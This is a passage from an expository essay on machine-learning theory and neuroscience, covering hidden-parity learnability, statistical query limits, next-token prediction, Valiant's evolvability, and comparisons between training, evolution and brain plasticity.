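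The examples also contain enough information to identify the subset. For 50 bits, 60 random examples determine it more than 99.9% of the time. Each example gives an equation about which positions belong to the subset, and a computer can solve these equations by elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations.

Gradient descent needs a sign that one set of weights is slightly better than another, and parity gives almost none. Suppose the secret subset has 20 positions and a learner has found 19 of them. Its predictions will still be right exactly half the time, because the missing bit flips the answer in half of all strings. Any two different subsets give labels that agree on exactly half the strings, so no wrong guess scores better than any other.

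Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved how little the gradient reveals. Fix the weights of any network, and calculate the gradient of its average error for each of the 2^*n* possible subsets. The variance of these gradients, which measures how much they differ from one target to another, is at most

*G*² / 2^*n*,

where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. For *n* = 50, the bound is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ times *G*². Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical difference between gradients is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times *G*. A trainer who estimates the gradient by averaging over random examples would need something like 10^15 of them before a difference that small stood out from the sampling error.

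Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to express every parity function on its inputs. Training became harder as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than chance within any reasonable training time. A deeper or wider network would not remove the problem, because the bound holds for any architecture. The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits determine the parity. If the target is always the parity of the whole string, the bound does not apply, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn it.

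This limit on learnability is a case of origin affecting ability. Without further help, a network trained by ordinary gradient descent on such examples would almost certainly not compute a 50-bit hidden parity, but it would if its weights were set by an engineer who had solved the equations.

### Learning from averages

The parity result is an instance of an older theory. In statistical query learning, the learner never sees individual examples. It may ask for the average value of any quantity over all the examples, such as how often the third bit agrees with the label, and it receives an answer that is accurate to within a tolerance, τ. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the formal definition: for a query φ with values between 0 and 1, the answer *v* may be any number such that

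|*v* − E[φ(*x*)]| ≤ τ,

where E[φ(*x*)] is the true average.

The difficulty of a problem for such a learner depends on how many nearly uncorrelated targets the problem contains. If there are *d* of them, any statistical query learner needs at least (*d*τ² − 1)/2 queries with tolerance τ to do even slightly better than guessing, according to the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). For hidden parity on *n* bits, *d* is 2^*n*. With a tolerance of 0.001, 50 bits require more than 500 million queries, and 100 bits about 6 × 10^23.

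A gradient computed over a large batch of examples is an average, and any computer calculates it with some error. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain, methods that work with approximate gradients are therefore a form of statistical query learning and have the same limits. So does evolution in Leslie Valiant's mathematical model, where selection responds only to average performance.

Learners that use individual examples can do better than those that use only averages, even when some labels are wrong. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes a restricted class of parity problems in which the secret subset lies within a short initial part of the string. No statistical query method can learn this class with a reasonable number of questions and a reasonable tolerance, but another algorithm can learn it efficiently from noisy examples. The obstacle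 is the restriction to averages, so it doesn't apply to every way of learning from data.

### What a specially built start can do

Ordinary training uses batches, but updating the weights after every single example can make a large difference. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that, for any task that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including hidden parity, one can build a network and starting weights from which gradient descent on single examples learns it almost as accurately.

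Abbe and Sandon require starting weights that do not depend on which target the learner will face, so the weights cannot contain the answer. Without this requirement the result would be trivial, since anyone who knew the secret subset could set the weights to compute its parity. They build a network in which the gradient updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, with some of the weights serving as its memory. For hidden parity, training could in effect solve the simultaneous equations. The result still holds with a small amount of random noise in the updates.

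But they also proved that no starting weights help with hidden parity if each update uses the gradient averaged over all possible examples, with a tiny amount of noise. For large enough *n*, training fails if it takes fewer than 2^(*n*/10) steps and the variance of the noise is at least 2^(−*n*/10), provided that the network is of reasonable size and the learning rate and gradients stay within similar bounds. Averaging mixes the information from different examples, leaving almost none about the secret subset. Full-gradient training can succeed with reasonable resources, but only if the size *k* of the secret subset stays fixed as the strings get longer.

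A later paper, *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), found that what gradient descent can learn depends on how precisely it calculates gradients relative to the batch size. It can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples if the calculations are precise enough, but it can do no more than statistical query learning when they are coarse and the batches are large.

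These results all concern learnability, and they rule out any simple statement that gradient descent can or cannot learn hidden parity. But nobody trains language models from a start like Abbe and Sandon's, and Abbe and Sandon say there may be no practical reason to do so. For the dispute over origins, their result mainly shows that "trained by gradient descent" is an incomplete description of how a system came about. The description also needs to include the starting weights, the batch size and the precision, which can in principle determine whether training succeeds.

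### Training text that shows the steps

A more practical way to make hidden parity learnable is to show the learner intermediate results, such as the running parity, along with the final answer in each training example. For the string 10110 and the secret positions one, three and four, the running parity is 1, then 0, then 1. The learner then only has to find the single bit that accounts for each change. For 50-bit strings, this means checking at most 2,500 possibilities (up to 50 candidate bits at each of up to 50 steps) instead of 2^50 subsets. Each correct step also improves the predictions by itself, so the gradient provides a useful direction for training.

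Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed a similar effect with pictures. They showed a network several images, each containing a sloping line, and trained it to determine whether the number of upward slopes was odd or even. Training on the final answer alone was much slower than training that also gave the network the direction of each slope. As the number of images grew, training on the final answer alone made no visible progress, even though it ran for 20,000 steps and the other method ran for only 2,500.

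Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which a very simple next-token predictor will learn to approximate it. The predictor can even be linear, which means it scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the tokens so far.

The exclusive-or problem shows how this is possible. A linear predictor cannot give the answer in one step, for the same reason that a single threshold unit cannot. But it can answer correctly in all four cases if it first writes a token *z* that is 1 when *x*1 + *x*2 ≥ 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and then answers 1 when *x*1 + *x*2 − 2*z* ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each token is the output of one threshold gate, so a predictor that writes enough tokens can reproduce a circuit of such gates. The training text supplies the correct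 value of every intermediate token, so the predictor only has to learn one gate at a time. Linear predictors are easy to train, so the complete procedure is learnable.

Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity. For hidden parity, on the order of log *n* tokens are enough, whereas an earlier proof by Wies and colleagues used about *n*. A predictor that can combine more bits in one step needs fewer tokens, but each step is harder to learn because there are more possible subsets of bits to choose from. With 50 bits, there are about 1,300 subsets of at most two bits and about 2.4 million of at most five.

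Malach trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using text that spelled out the intermediate steps. It got exactly the right answer on 96.9% of problems it hadn't seen, the same score as Goat, a transformer with 7 billion weights that other researchers had trained on arithmetic. GPT-4 had scored 5.3%. The comparison with GPT-4 shows how much a learner can gain from seeing the steps, but it shows little about architecture, because Malach's network had seen 100 million worked examples of this one task.

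Malach's theorem is compatible with Yann LeCun's objection that errors build up as a model writes, because it requires greater accuracy at each token for longer texts. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Reducing the chance at each token to 0.025% is enough to keep the chance of any error below 5%, but this requires more training data.

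So next-token prediction as such does not confine a system to a small class of computations. But the theorem requires the training text to contain the intermediate steps, which someone or something must already be able to produce. People often publish an answer without their working, and for many problems nobody knows the steps. Even when the text shows steps, models learn some kinds more easily than others. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models from scratch to find shortest paths and found that they learned long-winded working more readily than efficient working. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for a shortage of worked examples. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses parity training in which only some texts show the steps, and finds that the first round of reward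 works like further next-token prediction with a different proportion of such texts.

### A path-finding task that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, looked for a simple task in which the text leaves out the step that matters. They used a star-shaped graph of numbered points, with several arms leading out from a central point. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the centre and the end of one arm. The correct answer is the path from the centre to that end.

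Suppose the centre is 7 and there are two arms, 7 → 12 → 45 → 3 and 7 → 88 → 20 → 61. If the goal is 61, the answer is "7, 88, 20, 61". The hard part is choosing between 12 and 88. This is easy if you start at the goal and work backwards, since only one connection leads to 61, only one to 20, and so on.

Standard next-token training does not lead the model to this method. At each position, the model receives the correct answer up to that point and has to predict the next token. Given "7, 88", it can find 20 by looking for the connection that starts at 88, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

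The shortcut predicts every point except the first one after the centre, so that token is now the only one left from which the model could learn to plan. Predicting it requires a chain of correct backward steps, and one wrong step ruins the result. If each step had ten candidate operations, there would be 100,000 combinations for five steps and 10^20 for 20 steps. As with hidden parity, the error signal hardly distinguishes a nearly correct procedure from a useless one.

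Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 such graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. They also tried two changes. In one, they replaced the revealed part of the answer with placeholder tokens, so the model had to produce the whole path from the graph alone. In the other, they kept ordinary next-token training but wrote the answer backwards, from the goal to the centre. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a transformer already trained on ordinary text, got completely correct.

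| Arms | Points per path | Chance | Standard training | Placeholders | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, the model in effect picked an arm at random and followed it. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this by giving trained models a randomly chosen first point. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, even when it led away from the goal. A model given the correct first point made very few mistakes even on paths of 40 points, so errors building up along the path could not explain the failures.

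The successes show that the architecture can express the task, so the failure lies in learning it. The placeholder method is less dependable than the reversed answer because it failed completely on the longest paths and on the graphs with 20 arms. Two smaller models trained from scratch also mostly failed with it. But the same GPT-2 architecture went from guessing to near-perfect scores on several graphs when only the training objective changed. This is strong evidence that the objective can determine which of the expressible computations training finds.

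Bachmann and Nagarajan's result is weaker evidence against next-token prediction in general, because the models trained on reversed answers also used next-token training and succeeded on every graph in the table. This fits Malach's theorem, because a path written backwards shows each step just before the model has to use it. A chatbot that writes the backward path in its chain of thought could then give the path in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan also say that their result does not contradict Malach's, since their standard training text never shows the backward steps before the first choice.

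They also acknowledge that they have no formal proof that standard training must fail, did not test very large models, and don't know whether the problem affects ordinary writing. Their plausible but untested conjecture is that a model trained only on finished stories would write arbitrary plot twists, because it would learn to explain each twist from the preceding text but never learn to plan one.

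*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found that next-token training did no better than chance when the graph was in the prompt. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tried to overcome this failure by training models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. The results suggest that this helps a model find a general method from limited data, though the researchers do not consider them conclusive. They also note that some earlier successes with other objectives used new graphs in every batch, which is easier than learning from a fixed set of 200,000.

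Next-token training can also build features at one position that are useful only for predicting much later tokens. Attention carries information forward from earlier positions, so an error at a late token changes the weights that process those positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested how much this influence of late errors on earlier positions matters by blocking it during training. On a simple majority-vote task, models trained this way still scored between 96% and 100%. On a conditional version of the task, they reached only 76%, while models with ordinary next-token training scored at least 99%.

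## Whether learning and evolution build different mechanisms

Neither gradient descent on large batches nor natural selection in Leslie Valiant's mathematical model can find a hidden parity function. But two processes that share this limit may still build different mechanisms for a function they can both find. People who expect brains and trained networks to work differently often cite evolution as the reason. Their argument depends on which part of a brain's history we compare with a network's training.

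### What to compare training with

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained network. No algorithm corresponds to evolution in this comparison, because engineers design the learning algorithm themselves. He expects them to keep doing so, because automated search is good at designing things that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as a program that labels pictures. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute, often running for weeks at a time, but rest on principles simple enough for people to work out.

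Byrnes predicted that an AI system as capable as a person would probably have to keep learning while people use it. If its weights stayed fixed, training would have to build a second learning method inside the network, and developers would in effect have to solve the same hard problem twice. How to reward the second method is also unclear. A quiz on a biology textbook, for example, would reward a network that already knew the material as much as one that learned it by reading, so it would not specifically reward learning. Byrnes wrote when GPT-3 was the leading example, and he granted that it could already work some things out without new training.

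In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman argues that training corresponds to evolution, and in-context learning to learning within a human lifetime. This would explain why training needs far more text than any child hears, and why training on a new skill can wipe out an old one. It would also mean that the equivalent of a child's quick learning is in what a model does with its prompt.

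The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, use the same comparison to defend Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with a universal grammar. Some critics say language models refute the theory because they learned grammar without one. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that training corresponds to the process that gave humans their innate grammar, so its success doesn't show whether a child could start from a blank slate. They add that a model doesn't start from one either, since its architecture acts as a "digital genome". Their account predicts that a trained model will pick up an unfamiliar human language from little data but will struggle, as people do, with an invented language that breaks the rules of universal grammar.

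Their comparison is imprecise in places. They define evolution as blind variation and selection in a population over generations, but gradient descent uses the error to calculate how to change a single network. Their "population" is the set of all possible weights, nearly all of which never exist in any network. They also claim that models go through more generations than life has in its whole history. But a model that trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of several million takes at most a few million steps, whereas bacteria dividing once a day for three billion years would have gone through about a trillion generations.

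In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander, like Byrnes, compares next-token training to a lifetime of learning, but he also compares evolution to the AI companies that design the training. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution gave people ways to learn. AI companies did the same for their models because writing in every fact by hand was inefficient. If the comparison holds, people and machines should have broadly similar world models.

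The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also describes two loops, but thinks training has to do what both loops do. His 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, suggests that "supervised evolution" would be no more or less accurate a name for it than "supervised learning". The table shows why no single comparison fits.

| | Evolution | Learning in a lifetime | Training a network |
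|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Source of the changes | Random mutation, then selection | The animal's experience | A calculation from the error |
| Starting point | The parents' genes | A brain that genes have partly wired | Usually random weights |
| What a child or copy receives | Genes | None of the parent's learned connections | Every weight |

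Training starts without a useful brain, as evolution does, but changes connections directly, as lifetime learning does. Anyone who predicts different mechanisms because the origins differ therefore has to say which of these rows produces the difference.

### Whether brains learn by predicting their senses

Alexander's comparison is closest if brains learn mainly by predicting the next piece of sensory data. He says neuroscientists increasingly accept this theory, known as predictive coding, but his only support is a definition from Wikipedia.

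The theory makes two claims that need separate evidence. One is that brain cells signal the difference between what the brain expected and what the senses delivered, and there is good evidence that some do. *Sensorimotor Mismatch Signals in Primary Visual Cortex of the Behaving Mouse* (Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener, 2012) describes an experiment in which mice ran through a virtual corridor that moved past at their running speed. When the researchers briefly froze the corridor, some cells in the visual cortex responded strongly, although nothing new had appeared on the screen. Earlier, Rao and Ballard (1999) had shown that a model trained to predict patches of natural images developed units that behaved like certain cells in the visual cortex.

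The other claim, which a parallel with next-token training requires, is that the brain changes its connections mainly in response to these differences. The evidence for this is much weaker. A cell that responds to surprise might direct attention or correct a movement without driving most learning. Zador notes that pioneers such as Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton believed that people learn mostly without labelled examples, and that no known principle rules out a powerful method for doing so. But he doubts that such a method could explain everything animals can do, because many have too little time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt.

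His best example is the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels of different length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. These mice inherit a complex behaviour they had no chance to copy, unlike Dretske's bird, which had to eat a monarch before it avoided others. So prediction may be one important way brains learn, but the claim that brains and language models acquire their abilities by the same method goes well beyond the evidence.

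### Why the genome cannot list the brain's connections

Zador's main argument is a calculation. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, each of which is one of four chemical letters and so carries at most 2 bits. That makes about 6 × 10⁹ bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list would need

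10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every nucleotide described wiring. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate a gap of five to six orders of magnitude for the human cortex alone. They find that a list of connections would fit easily in the genome of the worm *C. elegans*, which holds about 2 × 10⁸ bits. A table showing which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which takes at most 9 × 10⁴ bits.

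Human evolution must therefore supply rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience. The calculation does not show how much of the finished brain comes from learning, because a short rule can specify a huge circuit. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Byrnes first used the number of synapses to argue that people learn almost everything they know, but added a correction after a reader pointed out that 100 trillion synapses in a regular grid would store no information.

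Buckman acknowledges that the difference in scale somewhat weakens his comparison. A model with 405 billion 16-bit weights holds up to 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about a thousand times the capacity of the genome. It also starts each conversation with far more knowledge than a newborn baby. One of his readers replied that the part of a model that matters is probably much smaller than its full set of weights, which may be true but is hard to measure.

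Zador suggests that the genome's small size may be an advantage, because wiring rules that have to serve many parts of the brain should be more general, and so more useful for new tasks, than a list of connections. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this by having a small network, representing the genome, generate the weights of a large network that recognises handwritten digits. The small network has about 2,000 weights and the large one about 600,000. The small network receives the labels of two units in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network on digits, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, and restarted the large network from the weights the small one produced.

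A large network built this way recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% after full training. The mechanism seemed to change too. The compressed network's main features looked like edge and stripe detectors, while an ordinary trained network's looked more like templates for particular digits.

The expected gain in generality was less clear. The digit network learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly from its compressed weights than from a random start. On colour photographs, another compressed network started at 76% but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. Its first two layers helped more than directly copied layers with a new task, reading house numbers. Both networks in these experiments learned by gradient descent, so the difference in their features is evidence about compression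 rather than natural selection.

### What selection can find in Valiant's model

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asks which functions selection can produce in a realistic time with a realistic population. He assumes that for each set of conditions *x* there is a best response *f*(*x*), coded as +1 or −1. The conditions might be which proteins are present in a cell, and the response whether to make another one. If the organism responds with *r*(*x*), its performance is

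Perf(*r*) = Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*),

where *D*(*x*) is how often the conditions *x* occur. Performance is 1 when the organism always responds in the best way and 0 when it does so half the time.

Feldman and Valiant, in *The Learning Power of Evolution* (2008), describe one generation as follows.

1. The current organism produces a limited number of mutants.
2. Each mutant's performance comes from a limited sample of experiences.
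3. If some mutants beat the current organism by at least a fixed margin, one of them takes its place. Otherwise, chance picks among the variants that do about equally well, including the organism itself.

A class of functions is evolvable if this process comes close to any target in the class, from any starting point, without the population or the number of generations growing exponentially.

Suppose the best response is +1 when conditions 1 and 4 both hold and -1 otherwise, and that every condition holds half the time, independently of the others. If an organism responds to conditions 2 and 3 instead, its performance is 0.25. A mutation that swaps condition 2 for condition 1 raises this to 0.5, and another that swaps condition 3 for condition 4 raises it to 1. Selection can favor each mutation because each improves performance. With 50 conditions, there are about 2,500 ways to add, drop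 or swap one, so a modest population can try them all. With a hidden parity, every wrong subset of conditions scores exactly 0, so no mutation improves performance unless it produces the right subset.

Parity can be learned by other methods, so Valiant concludes that what can evolve is a proper subset of what can be learned. Vitaly Feldman identified the subset in 2008, and *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) describes it as exactly the classes that can be learned from correlational statistical queries. These are a restricted form of the statistical queries that also describe large-batch gradient descent. The only average the learner can query is E[*f*(*x*)*g*(*x*)], the correlation between the target *f* and some function *g*.

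How much the restriction matters depends on what the learner knows about its surroundings. Because the label is always +1 or −1, the quantity ψ in any general query splits into two parts:

ψ(*x*, *f*(*x*)) = ½[ψ(*x*, 1) + ψ(*x*, −1)] + ½*f*(*x*)[ψ(*x*, 1) − ψ(*x*, −1)].

The first part doesn't involve the target, so a learner that knows how often each set of conditions occurs can work it out alone. The second part is a correlational query, so selection can match the more general learner when the distribution of conditions is fixed. But Feldman showed that a single evolutionary mechanism that has to work for every distribution cannot evolve decision lists (ordered sets of if-then rules), although a learner using general statistical queries can learn them.

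*Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the equivalence still holds when the best response slowly changes over the generations. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, found a large new class of evolutionary procedures that work in the model, which suggests that selection is more versatile than the few known examples indicated.

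Valiant's limit applies to what selection can build directly in a single stage. He suggests that real evolution goes through many stages, each making the next target reachable. Selection may also build a learner, which can then find things that selection could not. No human ancestor evolved a solution to a 50-bit hidden parity problem, but a person who has learned to solve simultaneous equations can find the hidden subset of bits from a few dozen examples. So even if evolution and gradient descent face similar limits, the brains and networks they build need not share those limits when they learn. The theorems also concern only what a process can reach, so they don't imply any difference between two finished systems with the same mechanism.

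### How small mutations resemble gradient descent

Valiant's model compares the targets that learning and evolution can reach, while Stephen Whitelam and colleagues compare the paths they take in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). Their version of evolution uses a single network. Each step adds a small random number to every weight, then keeps or rejects the change with a probability that depends on how the error changed.

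With one weight, the connection is easy to see. Suppose the error has slope *g*, and mutations are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The rule always accepts a change that lowers the error, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability *e*^(−βΔ), where β sets how strict selection is. Mutations up and down the slope are equally common, but the rule rejects some of the uphill ones. For small mutations, the average step is therefore about

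−½ βσ²*g*.

The average drift is a gradient descent step because it is proportional to the slope and points downhill. Single steps don't look like gradient descent, though. If σ is 0.01, β is 10 and the slope is 1, a typical mutation changes the weight by 0.01, but the average drift is only 0.0005 per step. After 100 steps, the drift adds up to 0.05 and the random wandering to about 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the drift is 5 and the wandering about 1, so the path looks like gradient descent with some noise.

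The correspondence is exact only as the size of the mutations shrinks to zero, though Whitelam and colleagues found in simulations that it also appears with mutations of ordinary size. This makes the comparison between training and evolution more credible than it first looked, since blind changes and calculated ones can lead to the same result. Buckman points out that calculating the slope is much faster. But selection needs only a score, so it works even where there is no slope to calculate, as when Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a chip.

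This result uses a simplified model of evolution that has no population or sexual recombination, and in which mutations act directly on the weights. In animals, mutations act on the genome, where one change to a growth rule can alter millions of connections at once. If evolution is why brains and trained networks have different mechanisms, this indirect effect of mutations on connections is a more likely cause than selection itself.

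### Selecting networks for how well they learn

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, compared three ways of setting the weights of the same small networks: gradient descent, a genetic algorithm, and a combination of the two. The genetic algorithm scored a population of networks, copied the best and added random noise to the copies. In the combined method, each network first learned for a while by gradient descent, and its score after learning determined whether it had offspring. The offspring inherited the weights their parent had before it learned.

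In one task, a network had to keep a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Networks produced by gradient descent and by the genetic algorithm both balanced the pole for the maximum of 1,000 time steps. The two kinds of network pushed slightly differently, but they agreed on the direction much more often than chance. In the other task, networks learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Under both methods, they first learned to tell plants from animals, then birds from fish, and finally one species from another.

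The combined method gave different results. Its networks were no better than untrained ones at balancing the pole, keeping it up for about 5 time steps, yet their pushes agreed with those of the successful networks more often than expected by chance. On the facts about plants and animals, they began to separate all the levels of category at once. After 4,000 generations of evolution, a network needed 148 passes through the data to master the task by gradient descent, compared with about 1,600 without any evolution.

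This agrees with the theory that selection and gradient descent tend to produce similar mechanisms when they optimize the same weights for the same goal. Selection produced a different kind of weights when it rewarded learning instead of performance, so the goal seems to have mattered more than the method.

The gain in speed is harder to interpret. The networks evolved on the same facts they later learned, so the experiment does not show that they became better learners in general. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes each, evolution also used about 40 million passes to save about 1,450. The gain could also come simply from the size of the weights. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights of their compressed digit network, its accuracy fell to chance, but it still learned markedly faster than a network with an ordinary random start. Shuffling destroys any innate structure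 and keeps only the overall mix of large and small weights. Shuffling the evolved weights in Midler and Pan Vazquez's experiment would show how much of the gain came from structure.

### Pictures that people bred

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, present the most striking evidence that different origins can lead to different mechanisms. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each network draws a picture by taking the position of each point and outputting its colour. A visitor chose the most appealing pictures from a small set, and the site mutated their networks to make the next set. Other visitors could continue from any published picture.

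The researchers took the networks behind a few well-known pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote them in standard layers. They then started with random weights in the same layers and used gradient descent to train new networks to draw the same pictures. The new pictures looked nearly identical to the originals.

The bred and trained skull networks differed internally. Kumar and colleagues mapped each unit's activity across the picture and varied single weights to see what changed. In the bred network, many units showed clean, symmetrical shapes. One weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. The trained network's units showed irregular patches, and changing one of its weights usually distorted several parts of the picture together. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure "fractured" because it handles one regularity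 in several separate pieces, and "entangled" because it mixes unrelated features.

The difference in structure doesn't change the original picture, but it affects what each network can easily become. A small change to the bred network gives another plausible skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured structure, and that it harms their ability to generalise, be creative and keep learning. Networks that each draw one picture are weak evidence for this hypothesis.

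The difference also has several possible causes. Picbreeder networks start with very few connections and add more over the generations, while the trained networks begin with random weights throughout. Visitors had no target in mind when they bred the skull. They saw each picture's mutated offspring, so networks that produced attractive variations were more likely to have descendants. The trained network had to reproduce one fixed picture, and nothing in its training rewarded a mouth that could open.

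An older experiment suggests that the fixed target matters more than the use of gradient descent. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used Picbreeder's evolutionary method but selected for similarity to pictures that visitors had already bred. The search usually failed to reproduce them, and its networks were more complicated than the originals. If the fixed target does matter more, the skull shows what an open-ended search by people with an eye for pictures can build, but is little evidence about natural selection. It still shows that two networks with nearly the same output can have very different internal organisation because of how they came about.

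### Tuning language models by evolution

Researchers have recently begun to tune language models with evolution strategies, a method that resembles both selection and gradient descent. It makes *N* copies of a model, adds different random noise ε*i* to the weights of each, and gives each copy a reward *Ri* for its answers. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that did well:

*W* ← *W* + (α / *N*σ) Σ *Ri* ε*i*,

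where σ is the size of the noise and α the size of the step. With enough copies, the sum points in the direction that raises the average reward of nearby models fastest. So although the method never calculates a slope for any single model, it estimates one by trial.

Many researchers assumed that evolution strategies would be hopeless for a model with billions of weights, because there are too many directions to try. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues tuned all the weights of such models with only 30 copies per step. On Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues used, their models did better than models tuned by standard reinforcement learning. Next-token training had already made the models capable before this tuning began, and a few copies may be enough when many small changes would improve the answers. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*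 (2025) trained a small language model from scratch that calculates only in whole numbers, which leaves ordinary gradient descent no smooth slope to follow.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning problems, but the models lost more of their earlier abilities. The changes to their weights were also far larger and spread over many more weights. Scores on the new task would not reveal this difference in mechanism, but it may have little to do with selection. Thirty random trials per step give a very rough estimate of the best direction among billions, so most of each step is noise, which could damage abilities that the reward didn't measure. Tuning the same model with many more trials per step would show whether the forgetting comes from the method or only from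 the small number of trials.

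## Hardware, software and the brain that rewires as it learns

Natural selection changes genes, while training changes weights. Some people conclude from this that brains have an advantage no trained program could match. They argue that evolution built the brain's hardware over hundreds of millions of years, and that what a person learns is only software running on it. In their view, a system that has only learned must lack what evolution built in.

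A language model also runs on hardware, which engineers designed. The argument therefore works only if the brain's hardware contributes something that neither engineers nor training could supply, and its proponents seldom say what that is. Critics usually dispute an earlier step, the claim that learning only adds software. Learning changes the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, so a learned ability is as physical as an inherited one.

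### What learning does to a brain

In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported an experiment on anaesthetised rabbits. They stimulated a bundle of fibres leading into the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories, and measured how strongly the cells at the other end responded to a single test pulse. Then they sent bursts of rapid pulses through the same fibres for a few seconds. Afterwards the test pulse produced a larger response, and in 15 of the 18 rabbits the increase lasted between half an hour and ten hours. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation. In its best-understood form, a signal arrives while the receiving cell is already active, calcium flows into that cell, and the cell adds receptors at the synapse, so the next signal has a stronger effect.

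Bliss and Lømo did not teach the rabbits anything, so their result could not show that animals learn this way. Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues came much closer to showing this in 2014. They took the fibres that carry sound signals to a rat's amygdala, a region involved in fear, and made them sensitive to light. They then activated the fibres with light while giving the rat a shock, and the rat learned to fear the stimulation. A pattern of pulses that weakens synapses then removed the fear, and a pattern that strengthens them brought it back. Learning can also add connections. Xu, Yu and colleagues found in 2009 that mice learning to reach through a slit for a seed grew new spines, the small outgrowths where many synapses form, within an hour of starting to practise.

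Larger changes are possible early in life. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets, removing the brain areas that nerve fibres from the eye usually reach and the usual inputs to the relay station for hearing. The fibres from the eye grew into that relay station, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles and formed a map of angles like the one in the visual cortex, but less orderly.

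In another experiment, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rewired only one half of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound, showing the light only to the normal half. When they later showed the light to the rewired half, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light. This is good evidence that the animals used their auditory cortex to see. The experiment shows how much a region's function depends on its input, but it doesn't show what ordinary learning can do, because surgeons had redirected the fibres.

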